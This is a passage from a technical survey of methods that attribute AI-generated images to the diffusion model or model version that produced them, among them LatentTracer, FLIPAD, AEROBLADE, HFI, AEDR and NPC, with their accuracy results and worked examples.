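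Across 17 pairs of models, average accuracy was 93.4%. RONAN's accuracy on the same pairs was close to 50%, because it accepted almost every picture. When checking for pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, it accepted 477 of that model's 500 and 485 of the 500 from Stable Diffusion 2-base. This would be expected if the search often gets stuck, because the calibration images would then have large, widely spread errors, making the threshold so high that nearly every picture falls below it.

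Wang and colleagues also compared belonging images with 500 real images from LAION, a collection of captioned pictures from the web. They used those captions as prompts for the belonging images, so that the two groups showed similar subjects. Average accuracy was 97.9%.

The table gives the number of images, out of 500 not generated by a model, that LatentTracer wrongly attributed to that model. A dash marks a model's own images and those of models with the same autoencoder.

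| Model under test | SD 1.4 | SD 1.5 | SD 2-base | SD 2.1 | SDXL | Kandinsky 2.1 | LAION |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4 | – | – | 53 | 55 | 81 | 65 | 10 |
| SD 1.5 | – | – | 55 | 54 | 85 | 66 | 9 |
| SD 2-base | 0 | 0 | – | – | 53 | 1 | 6 |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 12 | 11 | 46 | 46 | 82 | – | 0 |

LatentTracer wrongly accepted 9% of other models' pictures overall but only about 1% of the LAION images. It was good at distinguishing one model's pictures from photographs but much less reliable at telling one generator from another, which is the harder task and the one that matters in a dispute between companies.

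The 93.4% average also leaves out the three pairs that share an autoencoder (1.4 against 1.5, 1.5 against 1.4, and 2-base against 2.1). If LatentTracer scored the expected 50% on each, the average over all 20 pairs would be about 87%. The 500 pictures per model are also less varied than their number suggests, because they come from 50 prompts, many of them for fantasy or science-fiction art.

The AEDR paper tested LatentTracer independently on 1,000 pictures per model, generated from prompts based on LAION images, with half used for calibration and half for testing. Against a mixture of real and generated pictures, LatentTracer's accuracy was 91.4% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 96.4% for Stable Diffusion 2-base and 93.1% for Kandinsky 2.1, close to the figures from 2024. Its accuracy fell to about 50% on newer models such as FLUX.1.

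### Why errors are more common in one direction

LatentTracer's test for Stable Diffusion 1.4 wrongly accepted 53 images from Stable Diffusion 2-base, but its test for 2-base accepted none from 1.4. AEDR reports the same pattern. The test for Stable Diffusion 1.5 accepted 62 of 500 images from 2.1, while the test for 2-base accepted one of 500 from 1.5.

Part of the reason is the position of the threshold. Each model's threshold depends on the errors of its own pictures, and 1.4's is high enough to admit some pictures from 2-base. The AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, was 0.98 with 1.4 under test and 0.99 with 2-base under test, so the errors rank the pictures almost equally well in both directions.

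One decoder's pictures are probably also harder to reproduce than the other's. According to Laszkiewicz and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 2 has the same autoencoder as an altered version of Stable Diffusion 1.1. That autoencoder's file name includes "ft-mse", which suggests it was fine-tuned with mean squared error. Training on squared error favours smooth output, and smooth pictures are easier for any decoder to reproduce. Some of Stable Diffusion 2's pictures would then pass Stable Diffusion 1's test, while Stable Diffusion 2's decoder would be unable to reproduce the finer texture in Stable Diffusion 1's pictures. Neither paper tests this explanation.

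SDXL's pictures caused the most false positives for every model tested, between 53 and 85 out of 500. This is probably because SDXL's pictures are easy to reproduce in general. They are about 1024 by 1024 pixels, and neighbouring pixels tend to be more alike at that size than in a 512-pixel picture of the same scene. SDXL's autoencoder also has the same architecture as Stable Diffusion 1's, although its developers retrained it with larger batches of images. That similarity cannot be the whole reason, because Kandinsky 2.1 has a different type of autoencoder and still had 82 false positives on SDXL's pictures.

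The AEDR paper attributes the false positives to the lack of any correction for image complexity. RONAN used a reference model to correct for complexity, but this required a second search for every image, and LatentTracer has no such step. Examples in the LatentTracer paper fit this explanation. The paper links false positives to very bright images, which often have large areas with little detail, and misses to complicated shapes.

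In the AEDR tests, LatentTracer also gave very different results for Stable Diffusion 2-base and 2.1, which share an autoencoder. It accepted 244 of the 500 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 as coming from 2.1, but only one as coming from 2-base. The shared weights cannot explain this, so the cause must be the calibration images or the size of the pictures. Stable Diffusion 2.1 normally makes pictures of 768 by 768 pixels, and 2-base makes them at 512 by 512. Enlarging a 512-pixel picture to 768 adds no detail and makes it easier to reproduce, which may be what happened here.

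### Undoing only the last layer

Laszkiewicz and colleagues developed FLIPAD (Final-Layer Inversion Plus Anomaly Detection), a related method that needs less computation than these searches. It works backwards through only the last layer of the network. That layer multiplies its input z by fixed weights G, and an activation function such as tanh then squeezes the results into the range of pixel values. FLIPAD undoes the activation function exactly, which gives target values o, and then has to solve the linear equations Gz = o for z.

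Unlike the small grid in the earlier example, almost any picture now has a solution. In one of the GANs that Laszkiewicz and colleagues tested, z has 262,144 numbers and o has only 12,288, so the solutions form a space of 249,856 dimensions. The fact that a solution exists is therefore no evidence of origin. FLIPAD looks for the most typical solution instead, the one closest to z̄, the average of z over the model's own pictures. It minimises

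‖Gz − o‖² + λ‖z − z̄‖₁,

where the second term is the sum of the absolute differences between z and z̄, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose the layer computes z₁ + 2z₂, the average input is (1, 1) and the target is 5. Reaching the target requires raising z₁ by 2 or z₂ by only 1, so with a small λ the answer is close to (1, 2). A picture from another source tends to require unusual changes to the average input, and FLIPAD detects these changes.

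This is a lasso problem, a standard type in statistics. It is convex, so every local minimum is also a global one, and a single search from any starting point is enough. The paper also proves that the solution is unique with probability 1 if the layer is a convolution whose weights are drawn from a continuous distribution.

A small neural network then makes the decision. It is trained to place the z recovered from a belonging image near a fixed point and the z recovered from any other image far from it. The investigator must therefore supply examples of non-belonging images, such as the model's training photographs or pictures from another generator. LatentTracer's calibration requires only belonging images.

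On small GANs, inversion was worth the extra work. Laszkiewicz and colleagues tested eight generators of 64-pixel images, four trained on faces and four on bedrooms. FLIPAD's average accuracy was at least 97.7% on each, while the same type of detector trained directly on pixels ranged from 52% to 99.5%.

On Stable Diffusion, inversion added very little. The researchers trained FLIPAD on 2,000 images from version 2.1 and 2,000 from 1.4, then tested it on four versions, three of which were not in the training set. FLIPAD's accuracy was between 90.6% and 92.7%, and the pixel detector's was between 89.3% and 92.7%. An averaged noise residual like that of Marra and colleagues reached 93.75% on all four. Two of the four versions share 2.1's autoencoder, so their last layers are identical. The differences between their images and 2.1's must therefore come from the latents, and the pixel detector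 found them almost as well as FLIPAD did.

FLIPAD is much faster than a full search with repeated random starts. On an A40 GPU, its inversion took about 7 seconds per Stable Diffusion picture, and training the detector took another 3 minutes in total. The search, with ten random starts and 1,000 steps from each, took about 50 minutes per picture. FLIPAD's advantage over LatentTracer is much smaller, since LatentTracer took 22 seconds per picture on a different GPU.

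In the LatentTracer paper, Wang and colleagues compared LatentTracer with FLIPAD, using Stable Diffusion 2-base as the model under test. LatentTracer distinguished that model's images from those of four versions of Stable Diffusion 1 with about 98% accuracy, and FLIPAD did so with 90.6% to 92.7%. Wang and colleagues point out that FLIPAD ignores the information in all the decoder's earlier layers. LatentTracer's 98.0% accuracy against the altered version of Stable Diffusion 1.1 is puzzling, because Laszkiewicz and colleagues report that this version has the same autoencoder as Stable Diffusion 2. If so, the method should have failed to tell the two models apart. The two papers may have used different versions under the same name.

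FLIPAD also works only if the last activation function can be inverted. Tanh can be, but ReLU, another common choice, turns every negative number into zero, which loses the original value. LatentTracer doesn't have this restriction because it only runs the decoder forwards and computes gradients through it.

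## Comparing two passes through the autoencoder

A search like LatentTracer's takes many gradient steps for every picture. A test that needs much less computation skips the search and instead encodes the suspect picture, decodes the result and measures how far the copy is from the original. Researchers first used this single pass to tell generated pictures from photographs. It is poor at verifying that a particular model made a picture, but dividing its error by the error of a second pass gives a much better test.

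### One pass and its error

*AEROBLADE* (Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer, 2024) detects AI-generated images from the error of a single pass through the autoencoder. Like LatentTracer, it relies on a decoder reproducing its own images more closely than photographs. It measures the error with LPIPS, a distance that compares how an image classifier's internal layers respond to the original and its reconstruction. It computes this error with the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 1, Stable Diffusion 2 and Kandinsky 2.1 and keeps the smallest value.

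The test set had 1,000 photographs and 1,000 images from each of seven generators. Average precision was between 0.978 and 0.999 for every generator, where random scoring would give 0.5. When mean squared error replaced LPIPS as the distance, average precision for Stable Diffusion 1.1 fell to 0.53.

Choosing the autoencoder with the smallest of the three errors is also a simple way to attribute a picture. It picked the matching autoencoder for every picture from Stable Diffusion 1.1, 1.5 and 2.1 and from Kandinsky 2.1. A picture that is easy to copy gets a low error from all the autoencoders, so the ranking is hardly affected.

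However, the test is closed-set, meaning it assumes that the source is one of the candidates. At least 99.5% of the pictures from each version of Midjourney, a commercial generator with a private autoencoder, had their smallest error with Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder. Ricker and colleagues infer that the two autoencoders are similar. An investigator who knew only the three candidates would have attributed nearly all of those pictures to Stable Diffusion 2.

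### Plain pictures have low errors

A verifier has to compare many different pictures under one autoencoder, and their content affects the result. Ricker and colleagues cut their images into patches of 128 by 128 pixels and estimated the complexity of each patch from its file size after JPEG compression. The reconstruction error rose with complexity much more in photographs than in generated images. A patch of clear sky takes few numbers to describe, and any decoder trained on photographs can produce it, so its error is low whatever its source. Most of the evidence is therefore in the detailed areas.

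Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) showed in *HFI* that plain backgrounds can mislead the test. They took 1,000 photographs of jack-o'-lanterns from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and generated pictures of the same subject with Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2-base and Kandinsky. The Kandinsky pictures tended to have plain backgrounds, and their errors under Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder overlapped heavily with those of Stable Diffusion 1.5's own pictures.

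In a separate test with Stable Diffusion 1.4, the ten photographs with the lowest errors averaged 0.003. The ten generated pictures with the highest errors averaged 0.029, almost ten times as much, even though the test used the right autoencoder.

Their correction repeats the pass on a slightly blurred copy of the picture and subtracts the second error:

HFI(x) = d(x, D(E(x))) − d(F(x), D(E(F(x)))),

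where d is the LPIPS distance and F the blur. Blurring removes fine detail but hardly changes a plain background, so the subtraction mostly cancels the background's share of the error. The average score of the ten difficult generated pictures fell from 0.029 to −0.011, which put most of them on the correct side.

The correction also helped with attribution. In a test with 540 pictures per model, average precision for separating Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Kandinsky 2.1 rose from 0.815 with AEROBLADE's error to 0.997 with HFI. LatentTracer reached 0.998 but took 14.7 seconds per picture, while HFI took 0.26. The test covered only Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2-base and 2.1 and Kandinsky 2.1, so it does not show how HFI performs on newer autoencoders.

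### Why a single error fails on newer models

LatentTracer also relies on a single error, and it stops working on newer models. In the AEDR paper, Wang and colleagues tested whether it could identify pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5. It correctly accepted 478 of that model's 500 pictures, but it also wrongly accepted all 500 from SDXL, all 500 from FLUX.1-dev and 499 of 500 photographs. Its average accuracy was 49.0%, and it was 52.1% when FLUX.1-dev was the model under test.

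After LatentTracer's search, the errors for FLUX.1 were around 0.00001 for every picture, about a tenth of those for Stable Diffusion 2-base. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a typical value is then off by less than one of the 256 levels that an ordinary image file can store. FLUX.1's larger latent lets it reproduce other sources' pictures almost as well as its own. The small differences that remain depend heavily on how complex each picture is.

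The scores themselves overlap, so a badly placed threshold does not fully explain the 50% accuracy. In *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*, Wang and colleagues measured LatentTracer's AUROC at 0.998 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1-base, but between 0.54 and 0.77 for five other models.

Two of those five, SDXL and PixArt-XL, have four-channel latents like Stable Diffusion 1's, so the size of the latent cannot be the only cause. Both make images of about 1024 by 1024 pixels, which tend to be easier to reproduce than smaller ones.

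### The AEDR test, step by step

AEDR, short for autoencoder double-reconstruction, compares the error of one pass with the error of the next:

1. Pass the suspect picture x through the autoencoder to get x₁ = D(E(x)). Compute L₁, the mean squared error between x₁ and x.
2. Pass x₁ through the same autoencoder to get x₂ = D(E(x₁)). Compute L₂, the mean squared error between x₂ and x₁.
3. Divide the first error by the second to get the ratio L₁/L₂.
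4. Multiply the ratio by the picture's homogeneity H, a number that is 1 for a single even colour and lower for busy textures.
5. Accept the picture as belonging if the result is below a threshold.

The first error, L₁, has roughly two parts. One part, e, arises even when the picture came from this decoder, because the encoder does not recover the original latent exactly. The other part, g, is detail that the decoder cannot produce. For a picture from this decoder, g is close to zero, so L₁ is about e. For any other picture, L₁ is about e + g.

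The second pass always starts from a picture that the decoder has just made, so L₂ is about e in both cases. The ratio is therefore close to 1 for a belonging picture and close to 1 + g/e for any other. Busy pictures tend to have larger e and g, so much of the effect of complexity cancels in the ratio. The ratio also stays the same if a better autoencoder reduces e and g by the same factor.

The cancellation is not complete. Wang and colleagues found that the two errors differ little for plain pictures and can differ a lot for complex ones, so they added the homogeneity factor. The program reduces the picture to 32 levels of grey and looks at pairs of pixels a fixed distance apart. If P(i, j) is the share of pairs with levels i and j, then

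H = Σ P(i, j) / (1 + |i − j|).

In a row of pixels with levels 10, 10, 10, 10, all neighbours are equal and H is 1. In the row 10, 13, 10, 13, neighbours always differ by 3 and H is 1/4.

The threshold comes from 500 calibration images made by the model under test. The program places a small bell curve at each image's score and adds the curves, a method called kernel density estimation. This gives a smooth estimate of how the model's own images score. Unlike LatentTracer's formula, it doesn't assume the scores are normally distributed. The threshold is the score that only a small share α of this distribution exceeds.

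### An example with invented numbers

The table follows two pictures through the test. All of its numbers are invented, and the threshold is 1.2.

| | Busy street scene made by the model under test | Photograph of a plain wall |
|---|---|---|
| First error, L₁ | 0.00022 | 0.00009 |
| Second error, L₂ | 0.00020 | 0.00003 |
| Ratio, L₁/L₂ | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Homogeneity, H | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Final score | 0.55 | 2.7 |
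| Decision | accept | reject |

A test based on the first error alone would wrongly favour the photograph, whose error is less than half that of the street scene. The ratio of the two errors ranks the images correctly because the photograph's error is much larger in the first pass than in the second.

Homogeneity matters when the ratios are closer. Suppose another busy picture from the model has a ratio of 1.6 and another plain photograph has a ratio of 1.4. The ratios alone would wrongly make the photograph seem the better match for the model. Multiplying the ratios by the images' homogeneity, 0.5 and 0.9, gives 0.8 and 1.26, so the test accepts the model's picture and rejects the photograph.

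### Accuracy on eight models

Wang and colleagues tested AEDR on eight models, with 500 test images from each model and 500 photographs. The table gives the average accuracy for each model and the other source that AEDR distinguished from it least accurately.

| Model under test | LatentTracer | AEDR | Hardest source for AEDR | AEDR's accuracy against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 91.4% | 98.5% | SD 2-base and SD 2.1 | 98.0% |
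| SD 2-base | 96.4% | 99.1% | FLUX.1 | 98.2% |
| SD 2.1 | 61.7% | 99.7% | SD 3.5 | 99.1% |
| SDXL | 64.0% | 99.5% | FLUX.1 | 98.5% |
| SD 3.5 | 49.0% | 96.7% | FLUX.1 | 91.2% |
| FLUX.1 | 52.1% | 96.7% | SDXL | 87.8% |
| VQ-Diffusion | 54.4% | 90.9% | SD 1.5 | 86.4% |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 93.1% | 82.9% | SD 2.1 | 75.7% |

AEDR averaged 95.1% against other models' pictures, compared with 70.4% for LatentTracer. Against photographs, the averages were 96.9% and 66.7%. Wang and colleagues give the overall gain as 25.5% and call it a relative improvement in their conclusion. It must be a difference in percentage points, because going from 70% to 95% is a relative gain of about 36%.

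AEDR was also far faster, taking 0.5 seconds per picture on average, about 1% of LatentTracer's 55 seconds. In later tests on other hardware in *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*, the averages were 0.41 and 24 seconds, closer to 2%.

Most of the improvement came from the ratio. Without the homogeneity factor, AEDR's average accuracy would have been about 93% instead of 95%. The factor helped most with Stable Diffusion 2.1, where it raised accuracy from 90.6% to 99.7%, but it slightly reduced accuracy for FLUX.1 and VQ-Diffusion.

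The ratio also changed which distance worked best. In the test on Stable Diffusion 2.1, mean squared error gave 99.4% accuracy and LPIPS 90.7%, whereas LPIPS worked better in AEROBLADE. The squared error from the first pass depends strongly on how complex the picture is, and dividing it by the error from the second pass removes much of that dependence.

AEDR's accuracy for FLUX.1 against SDXL was 87.8%, but its false positive rate was high, at 23%. It accepted 495 of FLUX.1's 500 pictures but also 117 of SDXL's. It accepted 41 pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and at most nine from any of Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2-base and 2.1. SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 normally make pictures of about 1024 by 1024 pixels, as FLUX.1 does. Pictures of this size probably contain less fine detail per pixel than smaller ones, so g is small and the ratio stays close to 1.

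Confusion was less common in the other direction. AEDR's test for SDXL accepted only 15 of FLUX.1's pictures, perhaps because SDXL's smaller latent loses more of their detail. Its test for Stable Diffusion 3.5 accepted 78 of FLUX.1's pictures, or 16%.

These accuracies may be slightly too high, because Wang and colleagues chose the α for each model that gave the best accuracy on the calibration half of the data. The chosen values ranged from 0.003 to 0.085. For Kandinsky 2.1, the best value was 0.05, so if the calibration half had contained only belonging images, about 95% would have passed. The calibration accuracy was 83.5%, so that half must also have included images from other sources, probably the same models that the test then had to reject.

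An investigator who lacks such pictures has to fix α in advance. In *DNA*, which uses AEDR as the first stage of a larger system, Wang and colleagues set α to 0.03 by default and used 100 calibration images per family. Accuracy still averaged 97.8% across six families, but none of them has the kind of autoencoder used in VQ-Diffusion and Kandinsky 2.1.

### Evidence from later tests

*Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* also tested FLUX.2, whose 32-channel latent should make images from other sources even easier to reproduce. AEDR's AUROC was 0.998 for FLUX.2 and 0.993 for FLUX.1, so the larger latent did not weaken the test. At a false positive rate of 1%, AEDR recognised an average of 94.6% of the images that came from the model being tested, across seven models, and LatentTracer recognised 30.0%.

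The file name of PixArt-XL's autoencoder, "sd-vae-ft-ema", suggests that it is a fine-tuned copy of Stable Diffusion 1's. The images not generated by PixArt-XL came in equal numbers from seven sources, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1-base. If AEDR had been unable to separate PixArt-XL's images from those of just one of these sources, its AUROC could not have exceeded about 0.93. It was 0.998, which suggests that fine-tuning an autoencoder can change its trace enough that the difference is detectable from the ratio.

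The same research group ran all of these tests. In *MGI*, Zhao, Meintz and colleagues (2026), who work at a different institute, applied the ratio without the homogeneity factor to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. They fine-tuned each model on 2,500 photographs, then compared 1,000 of its pictures with 1,000 of those photographs and 1,000 photographs outside its training data. The true positive rate was at least 99.8% at a false positive rate of 1%, so the test rarely misclassified the model's training photographs as its output. But all the images that the model had not generated were photographs, so the experiment did not test difficult pairs of models such as FLUX.1 and SDXL.

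### Where the argument is only approximate

The AEDR paper attributes the ratio of 1 to the fact that an image generated by the model already lies within the model's distribution. In *DNA*, Wang and colleagues say more cautiously that the image lies near the set of images the autoencoder learned to reproduce. Their caution is justified, because even an image exactly in the decoder's range might not have a ratio of 1.

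The ratio is 1 only if the autoencoder makes the same error on x as on x₁. For a belonging picture, the backbone produced the latent behind x, whereas the encoder produced the latent behind x₁. Cozzolino and colleagues showed experimentally that these two kinds of latent differ slightly. If the encoder recovers the backbone's latents less accurately than its own, belonging pictures will have ratios above 1, which may be one reason some of them fail the test.

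AEDR can give slightly different scores when it tests the same picture repeatedly, because the encoder of a VAE outputs an average and a spread for each number in the latent, and AEDR draws the latent at random from that distribution. In *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*, Wang and colleagues tried a version that always used the most likely latent and first resized every picture to the model's usual size. Average AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.964, and average precision from 0.97 to 0.80. They made both changes at once, so the result does not show which caused the fall. Resizing is a plausible cause, because enlarging a small picture adds no detail for the first pass to remove.

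A non-belonging picture can also lie in the decoder's range. For example, a photograph passed once through FLUX.1's autoencoder, like x₁ in the test, should have a ratio near 1, but accepting it is a false positive under the definition in *DNA*. The same applies to a photograph with one corner repainted by the model, if the whole picture passed through the autoencoder.

A single ratio for the whole image can hide differences between fine and coarse detail, so SpCon, a later method from the same group, compares the two errors separately in each frequency band.

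### Autoencoders that the method excludes

AEDR is meant for continuous autoencoders, whose latents can take any value. VQ-Diffusion and Kandinsky 2.1 have quantised autoencoders, which replace each part of the latent with the nearest entry in a fixed list called a codebook. If the nearest entries are 0 and 1, a change from 0.49 to 0.51 moves the stored value from 0 to 1. The autoencoder may then reproduce its own pictures less accurately, which makes belonging images harder to distinguish from non-belonging ones.

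The effect was worst for Kandinsky 2.1, where AEDR accepted 215 of 500 pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1. LatentTracer did better on this model, and HFI separated Kandinsky 2.1's pictures from those of each of three Stable Diffusion models with an average precision above 0.998. Kandinsky 2.1's autoencoder evidently leaves a usable trace, but AEDR's ratio captures it poorly.

Zhao and colleagues adapted the ratio to quantised autoencoders by multiplying it by the quantisation error, the distance between the encoder's output and the codebook entries that replace it. They also suggested retraining the encoder, if necessary, to invert the decoder more accurately. On three models that generate a picture's codebook entries one at a time or in groups, the true positive rate was at least 99.3% at a false positive rate of 1%. For one of these models, RAR-XXL, they compared 169 training photographs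 with the model's near-copies of them. The AUROC was 0.975, so the test usually distinguished a photograph from its copy.

Some generators have no autoencoder to test. Choi and colleagues give two examples, the diffusion model ADM and the GAN BigGAN. Other generators, such as Adobe's Firefly and OpenAI's DALL-E 3, have private autoencoders. Ricker and colleagues suggest that developers could publish the autoencoder and keep the more valuable backbone secret. They would have to release the encoder as well as the decoder, because AEDR needs both.

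Publishing it would still identify only a family. The AEDR tests left out Stable Diffusion 2-base against 2.1 for this reason.

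## Telling apart model versions that share an autoencoder

Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.5 all use the same autoencoder, so a test of the decoder gives the same answer for all five. In *DNA*, Wang and colleagues measured how well one such test, LatentTracer, separates models within a family. They used six families of three to five models each, gave LatentTracer the family of each picture, and had it choose the exact model. It was right for 27.16% of pictures on average, compared with about 26% for guessing. AEDR's ratios also overlapped for the versions of Stable Diffusion 1.

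Any evidence of the exact version must come from the backbone, through the latents it tends to produce. An investigator who has the weights of every candidate can look for this evidence by adding noise to the suspect image's latent and checking how well each backbone predicts what it was trained to predict.

### Why the true source should predict best

The best possible guess at a clean latent, given a noisy one, is the average of all the clean latents that could have produced it, each weighted by its probability. Training on squared error aims for this average (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023, *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*). Predicting the noise is equivalent, because the clean latent can be calculated from the noisy latent and the noise. Two models that favour different pictures have different averages, so they make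 different predictions from the same noisy latent.

Suppose a latent is a single number, and the noise is so strong that the noisy latent gives no information about it. Model A produces 1, 2 and 3 equally often, so its best prediction is always 2. Model B produces 2, 3 and 4 equally often, so it predicts 3. On A's outputs, A's mean squared error is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.67 and B's is (4 + 1 + 0)/3 ≈ 1.67. The gap of 1 equals the squared difference between the two predictions, (3 − 2)². For real latents, if A predicts the true average for its own pictures, B's mean squared error on those pictures likewise exceeds A's by the mean squared difference between their predictions.

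For the output 3, however, B has the lower error. The source model has the lower error only on average, so an investigator needs many numbers per latent and many draws of noise.

A trained backbone is also an imperfect predictor. Users normally generate pictures with guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's effect on each prediction, so these pictures differ somewhat from the distribution the backbone learned. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the source's advantage as a hypothesis to test, and note that the training objective does not guarantee it for any single picture.

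### Native Prediction Consistency, step by step

Their test, the second stage of DNA, is Native Prediction Consistency (NPC). A backbone's native prediction is whatever it learned to predict, which is the noise in denoising diffusion and the direction from picture to noise in flow matching. Once AEDR has identified the family, NPC chooses among its members:

1. A captioning model, BLIP-2, writes a description c of the suspect picture.
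2. The family's encoder turns the picture into a latent z₀.
3. The program mixes random noise ε into z₀ at several noise levels t, with S different draws of noise at each level.
4. Every candidate backbone makes its prediction from the same mixtures and the same caption. The program records the squared errors and averages them over the S draws.
5. At each noise level, the program subtracts the candidates' mean error from each candidate's error and divides by their standard deviation.
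6. It averages these normalised errors over a selected set of noise levels.
7. It adds a fixed offset to each candidate's average and picks the candidate with the lowest total.

The error in step 4 has one formula for each kind of model:

- Denoising diffusion: e = ‖ε − ε_θ(zₜ, t, c)‖².
- Flow matching: e = ‖(ε − z₀) − v_θ(zₜ, t, c)‖².

Here ε_θ and v_θ stand for the backbone's prediction, and zₜ is the same kind of mixture of z₀ and ε that the backbone sees in training. If μⱼ,ₜ is candidate j's average error at level t, and mₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the candidates' errors at that level, the final score is

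Sⱼ = (1/L) Σₜ (μⱼ,ₜ − mₜ)/σₜ + bⱼ,

where L is the number of selected levels and bⱼ is the offset.

Using the same noise draws for every candidate matters because some draws are harder to predict than others, whichever backbone is used. If each candidate had its own draws, differences in their difficulty could outweigh the small differences between versions.

The normalisation in step 5 is necessary because the size of the error depends on the noise level. In denoising diffusion, ᾱₜ is near 1 for weak noise and near 0 for strong noise, and the squared error in the noise is ᾱₜ/(1 − ᾱₜ) times the squared error in the implied clean latent. The same error in the clean latent therefore gives a squared noise error 81 times as large at ᾱₜ = 0.9 as at ᾱₜ = 0.1. The table shows the calculation for three candidates, using invented numbers and assuming that model A made the picture.

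| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error at a low noise level | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Error at a medium noise level | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0.110 |
| Sum of the two errors | 0.920 | 0.910 | 0.990 |
| Normalised error, low level | −0.27 | −1.07 | 1.34 |
| Normalised error, medium level | −1.22 | 1.22 | 0 |
| Average of the normalised errors | −0.75 | 0.08 | 0.67 |

B has the lowest plain sum, because the larger errors at the low level dominate it. After normalisation, both levels count equally and A has the lowest score.

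The offset corrects for a version that predicts well on all images, including those the other versions generated. If A were such a version, calibration would give it a positive offset, and any offset above about 0.82 would change the answer in this example to B.

Calibration uses 100 images of known source for each candidate model. The program first tries each noise level alone, counts how often the correct model has the lowest error, and keeps the levels with the highest counts. These are usually low to intermediate levels, because little of the latent survives close to pure noise. The program then searches for the offsets that classify the most calibration images correctly.

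The computing time depends on the model family. For Stable Diffusion 1, Wang and colleagues chose 25 noise levels and 30 draws at each, which requires 750 runs of each backbone, or 3,750 for the five candidates. This took about 16 seconds per picture on one GPU. FLUX.2 needed only 375 runs but took 87 seconds, because its backbones are much larger.

### Accuracy within a family

Wang and colleagues tested NPC on 500 pictures from each of 24 models, with the correct family given in advance.

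| Family | Candidates | Guessing | NPC | Same generation settings for all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 5 | 20% | 95.08% | yes |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 4 | 25% | 98.55% | yes |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 4 | 25% | 95.80% | no |
| SDXL | 4 | 25% | 97.00% | no |
| FLUX.1 | 4 | 25% | 99.30% | no |
| FLUX.2 | 3 | 33% | 92.40% | yes |

The average was 96.36%. The best of five other methods reached 59.89%.

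The last column matters for interpreting each figure. In the Stable Diffusion 3 family, one model generated its pictures in 4 steps without guidance, while the others took 28 or 40 steps with it, so some of NPC's accuracy there may come from the difference in settings. Within Stable Diffusion 1, all five versions used the same prompts, sampler, number of steps, guidance and picture size, so the backbones were the only systematic difference. NPC identified the right version for 2,377 of the 2,500 pictures.

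The similarity of the candidates seems to matter more than their number. FLUX.2 had the fewest candidates and the lowest accuracy. With only two candidates to choose between, average accuracy was 94.87% for pairs from FLUX.2 and 98.54% for pairs from Stable Diffusion 1. Most of NPC's errors involved a few pairs of closely related models.

NPC cannot detect that a picture came from none of the candidate models. The normalised errors at each level always add up to zero, so some candidate is always at or below the average, even if every candidate predicts the picture badly. Wang and colleagues leave this problem for later work. One possible direction is to examine each model separately, as *Tracing the Roots* does for a related task. It uses a single model's predictions along the whole path from noise to picture to decide whether a picture is training data, a new output of that model or neither.

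### What the caption adds

Wang and colleagues repeated the test on two families with different text in place of the BLIP-2 caption.

| Text given to the backbones | Stable Diffusion 1 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The true prompt | 97.16% | 99.75% |
| BLIP-2 caption | 95.08% | 99.30% |
| "an image" | 73.60% | 91.80% |
| No text | 65.52% | 88.40% |

Without text, a backbone's prediction is an average over every kind of picture it can make. Adding the prompt narrows that average to pictures of the right subject, which is closer to the conditions under which the source made the image. The investigator does not have the prompt, so a caption is used in its place. Accuracy without any text was still more than three times the 20% expected from guessing among five versions, so part of the evidence does not depend on the caption.

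The test favored the captioning model because the true prompts were human-written captions from MS COCO, which are plain descriptions of photographs, much like the ones BLIP-2 writes. Many users write prompts full of style keywords or artists' names, which a caption may miss. The ablation does not include such prompts, and accuracy on images made from them could be lower than 95%.

The researchers also built the full two-stage system one component at a time. The caption raised average accuracy by 20.3 percentage points, far more than any other component. Shared noise added 6.3 points, the choice of noise levels 5.1, and normalisation with offsets 6.8. These figures depend on the order in which the components were added, since a later component can only correct errors that the earlier ones left. The contributions also varied by model family. For Stable Diffusion 1, shared noise added 12.4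 points and normalisation with offsets only 1.8.

### Spectral Denoising Signatures

Meshram and Chandrasekaran also study the backbone's predictions, and call the backbone the denoiser. Their method, Spectral Denoising Signatures, records how each prediction's error is spread over coarse and fine detail, whereas NPC records only the size of the error.

The program encodes a picture with Stable Diffusion 1.5's encoder, whichever model is under study. It divides the latent's frequencies into eight rings, from broad structure in the first to fine texture in the last. It then makes band-limited noise, which contains only the frequencies of one ring, rescales it to the strength of ordinary noise and mixes it into the latent. The denoiser predicts the noise with an empty prompt, and the program subtracts the noise it added from that prediction to get the error.

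Entry C[k, j] of the coupling matrix C is the share of the remaining energy that lies in ring j when the noise was in ring k, averaged over ten draws. With only two rings, if noise in the first ring left an energy of 3 in the first ring and 1 in the second, the first row would be 0.75 and 0.25. Using shares removes differences in total remaining energy between pictures. Eight rings give 64 entries, so three strengths of noise give 3 × 64 = 192 numbers, which form the signature at one noise level.

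Meshram and Chandrasekaran interpret the matrix through the denoiser's Jacobian, which lists how strongly each output number responds to each input number. They argue that C[k, j] is roughly proportional to the total strength of the responses in ring j to inputs in ring k, so it should describe the model far more than the picture. Their derivation uses the change in the denoiser's output when noise enters the latent, but the program instead uses the output minus the injected noise, so the derivation supports the interpretation only loosely.

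As a hard test, the researchers generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 500 with 1.5, two models that share nearly all of their weights. Three simple classifiers did little better than chance on pixel values or Fourier spectra, but a linear classifier reached 98.5% on the 192-number signatures, and 99.9% when they combined five noise levels into 960 numbers.

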